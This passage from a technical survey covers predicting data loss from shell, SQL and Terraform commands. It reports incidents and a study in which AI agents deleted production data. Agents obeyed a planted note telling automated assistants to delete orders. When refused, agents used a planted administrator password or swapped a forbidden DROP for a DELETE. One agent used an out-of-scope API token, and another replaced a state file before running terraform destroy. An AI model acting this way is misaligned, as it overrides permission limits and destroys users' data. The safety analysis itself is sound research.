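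A later French project, CoLiS, added a detailed model of the disk, representing it as a tree of folders rather than a flat list as SaSh does. The project studied Debian's package scripts, which run with full control of the computer. Its main study, *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* by Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, translated scripts into a simpler language with exact rules and then executed them symbolically. This produces a logical formula for each script that relates the tree before the run to the tree afterwards.

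One script, for example, uses `rm` to remove `/etc/rancid/apache.conf`. The analysis showed that the script fails if that path is a folder, because plain `rm` can't delete folders. The project also checked whether running a script twice has the same result as running it once. Debian requires this property so that a user can repeat an interrupted installation.

The Debian collection contained 28,814 such scripts. The project reported more than 150 violations of Debian's rules, and maintainers had already fixed over half of them when the study appeared. The translator rejected 23% of the scripts, partly because it didn't support wildcards. Becker and colleagues said they aimed to find bugs rather than prove scripts correct, since a real operating system is too complex to model completely. Their rules for following a path left out symbolic links.

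### When a path leads somewhere else

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar covered the post in *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, and the developer later removed it. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows folder entries that redirect to folders elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the working files. The mechanism is familiar, but the known details all come from the developer's account.

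Symbolic links on Linux can also make a path lead somewhere its text does not suggest. Suppose the folder `test` contains a link called `data` that points to `/srv/live`. The path `test/data/a.csv` then leads to `/srv/live/a.csv`. The commands `rm -r test` and `rm -r test/data/*` both name only paths under `test`. The first removes the link but not the live files, while the second deletes the live files because the shell follows the link when it expands the wildcard.

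To predict the difference, an analysis must determine where the links are and whether each command follows them. SaSh's list of paths distinguishes files, directories and deleted entries but has no entry for a link. Caruca never tests commands on links, and the Debian project's rules don't resolve links in the middle of a path. All three would treat a deletion under `test` as affecting only `test`.

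Links can also undermine a proof that a script deletes only permitted paths. The command `rm -r /tmp/work/cache`, the only one in the table that passed the sound analysis, deletes `/home/ana/cache` if `/tmp/work` is a link to `/home/ana`. The analysis is still correct about the text of the path, but a guarantee about files must cover every location the path could lead to.

The Windows deletion also damaged the project's Git database, and the developer could not recover the files' history. An analysis that counted files under version control as recoverable would have been wrong here because the same deletion could damage the history, though a copy on another computer would have survived.

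A checker with access to the disk can avoid the mistake by finding each path's real location and checking that it is inside the permitted folder. It must do this for every folder a recursive deletion would enter, and immediately before the deletion, because another program could replace a folder with a link after the check.

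## Predicting what a SQL statement destroys

Rules stored in a database can make a SQL statement delete rows from tables it doesn't name, just as a link can make a shell command delete files it doesn't name. SQL is otherwise easier to analyse than shell, because the database doesn't expand a statement into different text before running it, and because a program can read the schema, which describes the database's tables.

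### What a parser can settle

A parser can determine from `DELETE FROM orders WHERE year < 2020;` that the statement deletes rows, targets `orders` and has a condition. This avoids some errors of text-matching rules, such as the false alarm about `SELECT 'DELETE';`. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a query can contain a deletion, and a parser finds it even if the statement ends in a `SELECT`.

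A parser can't determine how many rows the condition selects, or even which table `orders` refers to. A database can hold one `orders` for production and another for testing, and the connection's settings determine which one the name refers to. The name may also belong to a view, a stored query that people can use like a table. Deleting from a simple view deletes rows from the underlying table.

An analysis can find some problems only by comparing several statements. *SQLCheck* (2020) describes a tool that looks for poor database design rather than destructive statements. The tool first applies rules to each statement's syntax tree separately. This misses faults that depend on two statements together, so a second phase also uses the application's other statements and the database's design.

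### Conditions that select every row

A statement can include a condition, as Soteria's rule requires, and still match every row. If the schema requires every order to have a total of zero or more, `DELETE FROM orders WHERE total >= 0;` empties the table.

A solver can detect that a condition excludes no rows without reading any data. It checks whether the schema allows any row that fails the condition. Here, a row would escape deletion only if its total were below zero, which the schema forbids. Whether `year < 2020` matches every row depends on the data, because the schema permits later years.

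Missing values complicate the logic. A `DELETE` with the condition `year < 2020 OR year >= 2020` removes every order that has a year but leaves orders without one. SQL treats a comparison with a missing value as neither true nor false, and `DELETE` removes a row only if the condition is true.

A wrong column name can also make a condition useless:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM closed_accounts);`

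`DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id IN (SELECT customer_id FROM closed_accounts)` looks like it deletes the orders of customers with closed accounts. But if the column in `closed_accounts` is called `id`, the database looks for `customer_id` in the surrounding statement and uses the one in `orders`, without reporting an error. It then compares each order's customer number with itself, so it deletes every order that has one, provided that `closed_accounts` isn't empty. An analysis can find this mistake only if it looks up the columns of both tables.

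### Whether a deletion can affect protected rows

Which rows a statement deletes often matters more than how many. For example, a company may have to keep certain orders for a court case. Suppose the column `legal_hold` marks these orders, and a query *Q* lists them. A deletion is independent of *Q* if *Q* returns the same answer before and after it, whatever the database contains.

*Queries Independent of Updates* (Levy and Sagiv, 1993) reduces the question of whether a deletion can change a query's result to whether two queries are equivalent. The original query, *Q*, is compared with *Q′*, which computes what *Q* would return after the deletion. The deletion is independent of *Q* exactly when the two queries return the same result on every database. If *Q* lists orders on legal hold and the deletion is `DELETE FROM orders WHERE year < 2020 AND legal_hold = FALSE;`, then *Q′* lists the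 held orders except those that are both from before 2020 and not held. No held order fits that exception, so *Q′* is equivalent to *Q* and the statement deletes no held orders. Without `AND legal_hold = FALSE`, *Q′* would omit held orders from before 2020, and the two queries would differ on some databases.

Levy and Sagiv worked with Datalog, a query language that allows recursion. Equivalence and independence are both undecidable for Datalog in general. They gave algorithms that decide some restricted cases and are sound for the rest, so when one reports independence, the deletion can't change the query's result.

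For simpler queries, the answer depends on which features they may use and on whether duplicate rows count. Researchers mostly study whether one query contains another, meaning that it returns every row the other returns on every possible database. If duplicates count, containment also depends on how many times each query returns each row.

| Queries may contain | Containment, duplicates ignored | Containment, duplicates counted |
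|---|---|---|
| Joins and equality conditions | Decidable (NP-complete) | Unknown |
| Unions of such queries | Decidable (NP-complete) | Undecidable |
| Joins, equality and "not equal" conditions | Decidable | Undecidable |

The unknown case has been open for more than thirty years, according to *Attacking Diophantus* (Konstantinidis, Li and Mogavero, 2026). The paper proves it decidable for a new class of queries, but the upper bound on the running time is doubly exponential. When duplicates count, equivalence is easier to check than containment. For two simple join queries, it is as hard as checking whether two graphs have the same structure (*Containment of Conjunctive Queries with Negative Information over Semirings*, 2026). *Time to Move on* (2026) uses the contrast between the two columns to argue for query languages without duplicates.

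Real SQL counts duplicates, but the more favourable results, which ignore duplicates, usually apply to deletions because it doesn't matter how many times a row meets the condition. NP-completeness is a small obstacle in practice because most statements are short. The main difficulty is that SQL conditions can contain nested queries, negation, counts and function calls. No method can decide equivalence for all of SQL, so an analysis has to report some deletions as unresolved.

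### One customer and 161 rows

A foreign key is a rule that a value in one table must match a row in another. In a shop's database, each row in `orders` might refer to a customer, and each row in `order_lines` to an order. The schema also determines what happens when somebody deletes a row to which other rows refer:

- With `CASCADE`, the database deletes the referring rows too.
- With `RESTRICT`, it refuses the deletion.
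- With `SET NULL`, it keeps the referring rows but erases their link.

Suppose customer 7 has 40 orders with three lines each, and both foreign keys use `CASCADE`. The statement `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 7;` names one table and selects one row, but the database also deletes the 40 orders and their 120 order lines, for a total of 161 rows.

An analysis can calculate this in three steps:

1. List the rows that the condition selects.
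2. For each foreign key with `CASCADE`, add the rows that refer to a row on the list.
3. Repeat the second step until the list stops growing.

With only the schema, the same procedure works on tables instead of rows, so it shows that `orders` and `order_lines` may lose data but not how much. If the foreign key in `order_lines` used `RESTRICT` instead, the database would reject the statement and no rows would be lost. If the one in `orders` used `SET NULL`, the statement would delete one customer and leave 40 orders that no longer show who placed them.

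The word `CASCADE` has different effects in other statements. In PostgreSQL, `TRUNCATE customers CASCADE;` empties every table that refers to `customers`, directly or through another table, regardless of the foreign keys' deletion rules. If the shop has 5,000 customers like this one, this removes 805,000 rows. `DROP TABLE customers CASCADE;` removes the table and the foreign keys that point to it, but leaves the orders in place. SQLite ignores foreign keys unless the connection turns them on. With them off, the original statement would delete one row and leave 160 rows that refer, directly or indirectly, to a customer who no longer exists.

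### What the analysis has to look up

| Information | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|
| The engine (the database program) and its version | Whether anyone can roll the statement back |
| The database and schema that the connection uses | Whether `orders` means production or test data |
| Definitions of tables and views | Which table will lose rows |
| Foreign keys and their deletion rules | Which other tables will lose rows |
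| Triggers and stored functions | Writes that the statement doesn't mention |
| Column types and constraints | Whether a condition excludes any rows and whether a conversion loses data |
| Row counts and the distribution of values | How many rows the statement will affect |
| The permissions of the account | Whether the database will refuse the statement |

Everything in the table comes from the database or the connection, but people also rely on rules that are stored in neither. Kalumin and Deshpande (2026), in *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, point out that most databases enforce only a few kinds of rules, and that developers put the rest in application code. In their example, a university platform stores people in three tables, for students, instructors and everyone else. Anyone can contribute to the platform, but an ordinary foreign key can refer to only one table, so the schema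 has no rule connecting contributions to people. An analysis of the schema would correctly predict that deleting a student removes one row, but not that it would leave the student's contributions without an author.

Language models that write SQL from the schema also miss rules that the schema omits. Kalumin and Deshpande asked two models for inserts and updates that were subject to six such rules, and none of the 60 statements checked any of them. In another 60 trials, the prompt listed the rules, and 40 answers added a condition that makes the statement do nothing, without an error, if it would break a rule.

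### Triggers

A trigger is code that the database runs automatically after a certain kind of change. In *An Algebraic Approach to Rule Analysis in Expert Database Systems*, Baralis and Widom describe a bank that keeps a separate list of accounts with low balances. One trigger removes an account from the list once its balance reaches 500. An update that raises a balance to 600 may therefore delete a row from a table that the update doesn't mention.

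Triggers can also start other triggers, forming chains. In 1995, Alexander Aiken, Joseph Hellerstein and Jennifer Widom published a static analysis of these chains. It builds a graph with one point for each trigger and an arrow from trigger A to trigger B if A can make a change that starts B. If the graph has no cycle, every chain must end, whatever the database contains. The analysis also checks whether the database's final state can depend on the order in which the triggers run.

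The same kind of graph can help predict data loss. Following the arrows from an update leads to every trigger it could start, and the code of those triggers shows which tables could lose rows. If the graph contains every trigger, the resulting list of triggers is sound, but it may include some whose conditions will never hold.

Baralis and Widom reduced such false alarms by examining values as well as names. One of their rules sets the interest rate to 0% on any account with a balance below 500 and a rate above 0%. The rule both reads and changes the rate, so a comparison of column names suggests that it could restart itself forever. Their algorithm works out how a change affects the rows that meet a rule's condition. After this change, the rate is zero and the account no longer qualifies, so the rule can't restart itself. Levy and Sagiv's method determines only whether a change affects a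 query's result, but Baralis and Widom also needed to know whether the change adds, removes or modifies rows in that result.

Some rules restart themselves but still finish. For example, a trigger might delete the oldest log entry whenever a log has more than 1,000 entries, with each deletion starting it again until 1,000 remain. Debray and Hickey note in *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules* that most methods check only whether the graph has a cycle, so those methods can't show that such rules stop. Their method handles many of these cases by reasoning about the rules' conditions.

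### Writes that the statement doesn't show

A `SELECT` can change data if it calls a function that does. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT close_account(7);` runs a stored function, but the statement doesn't show whether that function reads a balance or deletes a customer. An analysis has to read the function's code and the code of any function it calls. PostgreSQL lets developers declare that a function makes no changes, but the declaration is not a complete guarantee, because the function can still call another that changes data.

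Changing a column's type can lose data without deleting any rows. If `total` holds amounts with cents, the PostgreSQL statement `ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN total TYPE integer;` rounds them to whole numbers, so 19.99 becomes 20. If all the amounts are already whole numbers, the same statement loses nothing. An analysis can compare the two types and mark the change as safe if the new type can represent every value of the old one exactly. Otherwise, it has to check the data.

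Sometimes there is no SQL to analyse because another program will generate it. Antipov describes a case from July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 was working on a website with Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, whose name suggests a harmless comparison. One of its options takes the address of a "shadow" database, a disposable copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds from the project's history of changes. The agent supplied the production database's address instead, so Prisma reset all 22 tables. Two of them disappeared because the outdated history didn't include them.

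The command contained no `DROP`, `DELETE` or `TRUNCATE`. To predict the loss, an analysis would have needed a specification stating that Prisma erases the database at the address given in this option, and a way to recognise that address as production. With both, it could easily have predicted the loss, because the command was certain to erase the database.

Applications that assemble SQL while they run cause a similar problem. *Static Type Checking for Database Access Code* (2026) presents Oopsie, a checker for SQL inside Java programs. If Oopsie can't determine a statement's text during the analysis, it reports an error or, in a more lenient mode, leaves the statement unchecked. It detects invalid statements rather than destructive ones, but an analysis of destructive effects would involve the same choice between false alarms and misses.

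### What row estimates add

Most databases can estimate how many rows a statement will affect without running it. The `EXPLAIN` command displays these estimates, which the database uses to choose an efficient way to find the rows. A checker could, for example, require approval for any deletion estimated to remove more than a tenth of a table. This would catch ordinary-looking statements whose conditions select far more rows than the author intended.

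A database's row estimates come from samples and can be badly wrong. Suppose 10% of 100,000 customers live in Turkey and 5% live in Istanbul. If a statement targets customers who meet both conditions, the database may treat the conditions as independent and estimate 0.10 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 500 rows. The statement would affect 5,000, because everyone in Istanbul lives in Turkey. Estimates can also be out of date after a large import.

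A query such as `SELECT count(*) FROM orders WHERE year < 2020;` gives an exact count, but it takes longer, and the number can change before the deletion runs. Neither method automatically includes indirect effects, so a checker has to add them itself. In PostgreSQL, for example, the estimate for deleting customer 7 would be one row, not 161, because plain `EXPLAIN` doesn't count the rows that foreign keys will delete.

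### Twenty-two mistakes on four engines

In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) tested which safeguards limit the damage from a mistaken statement. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and decision rules before the main experiment. They develop a database tool, LibreDB Studio, and funded the study themselves.

The first part of the study involved no AI model. A script applied 22 mistakes to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite, skipping any that weren't possible on a given engine. The mistakes included dropping tables, deleting or changing too many rows, and running a cleanup meant for test data on production. Every fiftieth production row was marked with a legal hold, and the researchers counted a loss if any of these rows was missing or altered and the engine's own recovery features couldn't restore it.

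They compared two safeguards. The first was a denylist of text patterns that blocked destructive statements. The stronger of its two versions removed differences in comments and spacing before matching, but it used regular expressions, not a parser. The second was a least-privilege account with only the permissions an ordinary application needs. It can read, insert, update and delete rows but can't drop or restructure tables.

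The table shows the share of damaging cases that each safeguard prevented, where a case is one mistake on one engine. SQLite is absent because it has no user accounts.

| Type of mistake | Cases | Strong denylist | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping tables or other objects | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mass deletes | 12 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Mass updates | 6 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Schema changes | 9 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
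| A drop with an administrator password found in the data | 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Staging (test data) cleanup run on production | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wiping everything | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statements worded to evade the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A drop inside a transaction | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In total, the denylist prevented 38 of the 53 cases and least privilege prevented 29. These totals are a poor basis for choosing between them because Kaya and colleagues wrote both the denylist and the mistakes in the same week. The denylist prevented both mass updates in the collection, but this was almost guaranteed because it blocks updates without a condition and neither update had one. It might have missed a mass update with a condition that selects every row.

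Least privilege blocked schema changes just as predictably, since the account had no permission to make any. The denylist missed a statement that changed a column to a narrower type, which contains no obviously destructive word. This miss is better evidence than the denylist's successes, because it shows that patterns can miss a mistake even when the people who wrote them knew about it in advance.

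The safeguards complement each other, and together they prevented 41 cases. Six of the remaining 12 were mass deletes. Three were staging cleanups run on production. These were ordinary deletions that the account was allowed to make, and the only fault was the choice of database. The last three used wordings that the researchers knew the denylist would miss.

### Rolling back a DROP

Without prepared backups, 20 of the 21 mistakes that applied to at least two of the four engines had the same outcome on every engine they applied to. The exception was a script that started a transaction, dropped the table `orders` with `DROP TABLE` and rolled the transaction back. A transaction is a group of statements that a user can make permanent with `COMMIT` or abandon with `ROLLBACK`.

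PostgreSQL and SQLite treat the drop as part of the transaction, so the rollback restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB automatically commit the open transaction before they run the drop. By the time the script ran the rollback, no transaction was open, so the table was permanently lost. The automatic commit also makes any earlier changes in the transaction permanent. When the script used `DELETE` instead of `DROP`, the rollback worked on all four engines.

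For the same three statements, an analysis therefore has to predict no loss on two engines and the loss of a table on the other two. On PostgreSQL, a person or agent can rehearse dropping a table by doing it inside a transaction, looking at the result and rolling back. The same rehearsal on MySQL would destroy the table. Some PostgreSQL statements can't be rehearsed this way either. For example, PostgreSQL doesn't allow `DROP DATABASE` inside a transaction.

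### Restoring from a backup

Kaya and colleagues repeated the mistakes after setting up the minimum backup that each engine's documentation describes. For all engines except SQLite, this included a log of changes made after the backup, which can be used to restore the database to just before a mistake.

Without a backup, 17 of the 21 mistakes tested on PostgreSQL caused permanent loss, as did 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB and 15 of 17 on SQLite. With a backup, the researchers recovered every marked row on all four engines, even when they waited ten minutes first. This confirms that the documented procedures work, but the test was easy because the researchers made each backup immediately after filling the database, and nobody changed any data before the mistake. In practice, restoring SQLite from a copied file would lose everything written since the copy.

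The figures without a backup may also be too pessimistic for MySQL. MySQL keeps a log of changes by default, but the researchers filled the database with the log switched off. An administrator might be able to rebuild the data from a log that covers the server's whole history.

One mistake created a new administrator account. Restoring the backup removed the account on PostgreSQL but not on MySQL or MariaDB, because their backups covered only the application's data. A recovery can therefore restore every lost row and still leave a dangerous change in place.

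### Agents with small models

In the second part of the study, AI agents worked on nine database engines, not all of which use SQL. Kaya and colleagues ran six small models on a laptop. Five had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time. The agents received ordinary requests that carried a hazard they were not warned about. For example, one request was to reduce disk usage immediately because the disk was 95% full.

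The main comparison used four of the models, with 432 trials for each engine and account type. The table shows how many trials permanently lost marked rows on six of the engines. Cassandra and ClickHouse are databases for large collections of data, and Valkey stores values under keys instead of in tables. "Original rows" excludes trials in which the only rows lost were in a backup copy of the orders table.

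| Engine | Any marked rows, default account | Any marked rows, least privilege | Original rows, default account | Original rows, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | – | 27 | – |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |

On Cassandra, agents initially removed marked rows in 62 trials with the default account. Cassandra automatically saves a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and the researchers restored the data from these snapshots every time. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes but has no such protection for rows an agent deletes. The researchers added the recovery tests for these two engines after seeing their first results. They attempted each recovery within seconds, but a person who noticed a dropped ClickHouse table the next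 morning would have been too late to recover it this way.

With the default account, 215 of the 392 losses across all nine engines affected only the backup copy. In 154 of these trials, the prompt had told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list omitted the backup. The rate of destructive mistakes would be much lower if those 154 deletions were counted as following instructions.

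Least privilege prevented nearly all the losses on Valkey, where agents had mostly used commands that wipe a whole database. In 23 trials, an agent ran `FLUSHDB` to clear the test data but emptied production instead. `FLUSHDB` clears whichever database the connection is using, and the text of the command doesn't show which one that is. Every connection starts in database 0, where the researchers had put production.

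On PostgreSQL and MySQL, restricting the account mainly protected the backup copy. It hardly reduced the loss of original rows, because the agents could still use `DELETE`. In the full-disk task, agents were sometimes denied permission to drop or truncate a table and then deleted rows from it instead, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. They simply replaced a forbidden statement with a permitted one that had much the same effect.

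Many of the other original rows were lost because of a customer support note planted in the data, with instructions for automated assistants to delete every cancelled order. Agents that read the note followed them in 35% to 48% of cases on the four engines that use SQL. The resulting `DELETE` had a sensible condition and selected exactly the rows it was meant to remove. An analysis could therefore predict its effect perfectly without detecting that the user had never asked for it.

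Restricted accounts also led some agents to look for accounts with more privileges. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent used an administrator password that the researchers had planted in a table, and in all but one of these it did so after a refusal. A prediction that the database will refuse a statement therefore holds only while the agent uses the same account.

These rates don't carry over to other agents. Kaya and colleagues didn't test any of the strongest models and regarded the small ones mainly as a source of realistic mistakes. The number of trials also overstates the evidence, because there were only 36 different prompts per engine and repeating a prompt with the same model usually gave the same outcome.

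The trials allow a rough test of how well the form of a statement predicts damage. The researchers used text patterns to flag every trial in which an agent issued a deletion, an update or another potentially destructive statement. On MySQL with the default account, they flagged 262 of 432 trials, and 66 of those (25%) ended in permanent loss. On Cassandra, they flagged 246 trials, none of which ended in permanent loss. Many of the flagged statements were exactly what the user had requested. In tasks that asked the agent to delete particular test rows, the patterns flagged 90% of the trials with the default account.

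The patterns missed fewer cases than they wrongly flagged. Across all the trials, including extra ones on three more engines, 1,579 ended with marked rows lost or an existing table or similar object gone. In 63 (4%), no successful statement matched the patterns, though one of these was probably a fault in the test system. None of the 63 occurred on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB or SQLite. Most were on the search engines OpenSearch and Elasticsearch, whose commands for changing data have different names.

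## Predicting what an infrastructure command destroys

Terraform can list the resources a command would delete before deleting any of them. Users describe the servers, networks and databases they want in configuration files, and `terraform apply` changes the cloud to match. The command is the same whether it adds a label or deletes a database, so predicting its effects requires checking the configuration, Terraform's records and the cloud itself.

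### How Terraform computes a plan

A plan is a list of the actions that Terraform proposes. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the official manual page, describes three steps:

1. Terraform reads the current settings of every resource listed in its state file, the record of which real resources it manages. It does this through a provider, a plugin for a particular cloud service.
2. It compares these settings with the configuration.
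3. It proposes actions that would make the real resources match the configuration.

Terraform plans to create any resource that is in the configuration but not in the state file, and to delete any that is in the state file but not in the configuration. If a resource is in both with different settings, Terraform plans to update it in place where the cloud service allows this, and otherwise to replace it.

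| Mark in the plan | Action |
|---|---|
| `+` | Create |
| `~` | Update in place |
| `-` | Delete |
| `-/+` | Delete, then create a replacement |
| `+/-` | Create a replacement, then delete the old resource |

Suppose a shop keeps its orders in a database server on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The shop changes its name, and a developer edits one line of the configuration, from `db_name = "shop"` to `db_name = "store"`. In shortened form, the plan reads:

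```
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "main" {
      ~ db_name    = "shop" -> "store" # forces replacement
        identifier = "shop-prod"
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

AWS sets this name when it creates the server and doesn't allow it to be changed later. Terraform would therefore delete the server with all the orders on it and create an empty one. If the developer had instead raised the server's storage from 20 to 50 gigabytes, the plan would show `~` and the orders would remain. Both edits change one value on one line, so telling which one deletes the orders requires knowing the provider's rules for each setting.

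Renaming the label `main` in the configuration is also dangerous. The state file still lists the database as `main`, so Terraform plans to delete it and create another under the new label. The developer can prevent this by adding a `moved` block, which identifies both labels as the same database.

### Why a plan is not purely static

A static analysis could predict the loss in the `db_name` example from the two versions of the file and the provider's rules, if it assumed that the real server matched the old version. A Terraform plan checks that assumption by querying AWS. The plan is therefore a dry run against live information, and running it requires a network connection and an account that can read the resources.

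Planning also requires other people's code, since Terraform has to install the providers and any shared modules before it can compute a plan, according to a HashiCorp tutorial. A configuration can also have Terraform run an outside program during planning. Planning an untrusted configuration can therefore have effects, even though it doesn't carry out the changes listed in the plan.

Like `mv a x`, a configuration can have different effects in different states. *Hybrid Fuzzing of Infrastructure as Code Programs* (Coppa, Sokolowski and Salvaneschi) points out that this makes infrastructure programs hard to test, since the resources they manage are on a third party's computers.

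### What a plan can get wrong

Terraform reads only the real resources that its state file lists. If the file is missing, the plan proposes to create everything again, even resources that already exist. An old state file can have the opposite problem and list resources that nobody meant to include. Users can also skip the reading step with `-refresh=false` to save time, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect.

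People change resources by hand, so the real settings can drift from the configuration even when the state file is good. *Demo* (Bhagvanthakur, 2026) presents a tool that sorts these differences into four risk levels by resource type and setting. On more than 150 AWS projects, filtering by risk removed 73% of the alerts and kept 94% of the security-relevant changes. These figures don't measure how well the levels identify changes that destroy data.

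Some values are unavailable until Terraform applies the plan, so the plan shows them as "known after apply". If Terraform must postpone looking up a database's encryption key until then, it plans to replace the database, because the key might have changed and a different key would force a replacement. The plan includes this replacement even if the lookup would return the same key.

Cloud resources can also change between the plan and its execution, so HashiCorp advises developers to check the final plan again before applying it. A developer can save a plan to a file and apply it later, but Terraform rejects the saved plan if the state file has changed since. This check doesn't detect new data, so if a colleague loads a year of sales into a database that was empty when Terraform planned its deletion, the saved plan still applies.

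A deletion can remove more than the Terraform plan lists. AWS rejects a request to delete a storage bucket that contains files, but with `force_destroy = true`, Terraform's AWS provider deletes the files first. The plan shows one bucket to destroy, however many files it contains. Deleting an AWS database server through Terraform also deletes its automated backups unless the configuration keeps them, and the plan doesn't list each backup.

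A Terraform plan can also list deletions that won't happen. If an administrator has turned on AWS's deletion protection for a database, the plan may still include deleting it, but AWS will reject the request.

Finally, the program that computes the plan can have bugs. Spielmann, Zakhour and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing for Infrastructure-as-Code Engines*, warn that an incorrect comparison may remove critical infrastructure while the deployment appears to succeed. They tested Terraform and two similar tools, OpenTofu and Pulumi, by building the same infrastructure through different sequences of changes and checking that the results matched, using simulated providers instead of a real cloud. The tests exercised 98 statements in Terraform's code and 1,313 in Pulumi's that the official tests had missed, and Terraform's developers adopted three of the new tests. These numbers don't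 measure how often a plan is wrong.

### CloudFormation and Kubernetes

CloudFormation, AWS's tool for managing resources from files, previews an update in a change set. For each resource that would change, the change set lists replacement as true, false or conditional. "Conditional" means the answer depends on a value that isn't known until the update runs. Terraform plans a replacement in the same situation, so the change set represents the uncertainty more exactly. The change set also shows whether CloudFormation would delete the old resource, keep it, or save a snapshot before deleting it.

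By default, though, a change set compares the new file with the last one deployed without reading the live resources, so it misses changes people made by hand. AWS offers a drift-aware version that includes them. With either version, the update can still fail if it exceeds an account limit or needs a permission the user lacks.

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across a group of machines, has two kinds of dry run. With `--dry-run=client`, the command-line tool shows what it would send without sending it. With `--dry-run=server`, it sends the request, and the server checks permissions, fills in default values and applies the organisation's own rules but doesn't save the result. Some of those rules call outside programs, and if such a program might make changes even during a dry run, the server rejects the request.

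The server's dry run is a good test of whether Kubernetes will accept a request, but it can reveal little about what a deletion destroys. `kubectl delete namespace shop --dry-run=server` reports only that it would delete the namespace `shop`, a named group of resources. The real command also deletes everything in the group, including its claims to disk storage. If Kubernetes created the disks automatically, it deletes them too by default. To predict the loss, an analysis has to list the group's contents and check whether each disk is set to be deleted with its claim, much as it has to follow foreign keys in a database.

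### The DataTalks.Club database

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the database of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses. In February 2026, he was moving another website to AWS with Claude Code. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate, but he added the other site to the DataTalks.Club configuration to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

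On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev let the agent run Terraform on his new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform planned as though nothing existed and began to create everything again. The long list of new resources made him suspicious, so he stopped Terraform, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked the agent to use AWS's command-line tool to find and delete only the duplicates.

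Meanwhile Grigorev copied his old Terraform folder, including the state file, to the new computer and pointed the agent to the archive so that it could compare the resources. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. The agent then said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Grigorev thought this sensible and didn't intervene.

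At about 11 p.m., the command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the production system. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and course rankings. The automated snapshots disappeared too. Grigorev paid for a higher level of support, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. AWS restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows.

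A static check of the command's text could easily have flagged `terraform destroy`, but it could not have determined which resources the state file listed. Before the agent replaced the state file, the same command would have deleted only the duplicates, as Grigorev wanted. A check that also read the state file would have found the production database listed there.

Terraform's own plan would have listed the database as well, though not the snapshots, but the command ran with automatic approval, so nobody had to read the plan first. Fortune (2026) attributed the deletion to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but by Grigorev's account, the missing state file only led Terraform to create duplicate resources. The production system was lost because an accurate state file describing it replaced the one describing the duplicates.

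### The PocketOS volume

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a coding agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups in April 2026. Railway hosted the database.

The agent was working in a test environment (staging) when it had a problem with login credentials. It searched for an API token, a key that lets programs send commands to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. According to Crane's account, quoted by The Daily WTF, PocketOS had created the token to manage internet domains and didn't know it could also delete storage volumes. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the production database.

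Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway published the command in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests, to send a request containing `volumeDelete` followed by the volume's ID. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but the older interface that the agent called deleted the volume immediately.

Crane wrote that the call had deleted all the volume's backups, but Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable because the call had also deleted their records. He adds that Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of disaster. In either case, PocketOS could not restore the data on its own. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports a 30-hour outage, with the data back two days later.

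A static check could have found the word `volumeDelete` only by looking inside the request. A rule for `rm` or `DROP` would have missed it, and a rule against `curl` would block much ordinary work. The type of web request doesn't distinguish the deletion either, because Railway's interface uses the same type for harmless queries. To recognise the deletion reliably, an analysis would need to parse the shell command, then the data sent by `curl`, then the query language inside that data.

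The text of the request could not show that the volume ID belonged to a production volume, or that the backups would be deleted too. A checker could have queried Railway to identify the volume before letting the request through. It would also have needed a specification of `volumeDelete` stating that the call deleted backups and had no undo period. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to this interface, so the same request can now be undone for two days, and a specification written in April would be out of date.

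Kaya and colleagues observe that in both cases, a layer the agent could not reach saved the data. Neither owner knew beforehand that this layer would help, so anyone predicting the outcome from the backups visible in their accounts would have judged both losses permanent.

### Rehearsal and the order of changes

*Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) analyses Puppet configurations without querying a live system. Puppet sets up the software, files and user accounts on a computer. A configuration lists what should be present or absent, and Puppet can make the changes in any order unless the configuration specifies one.

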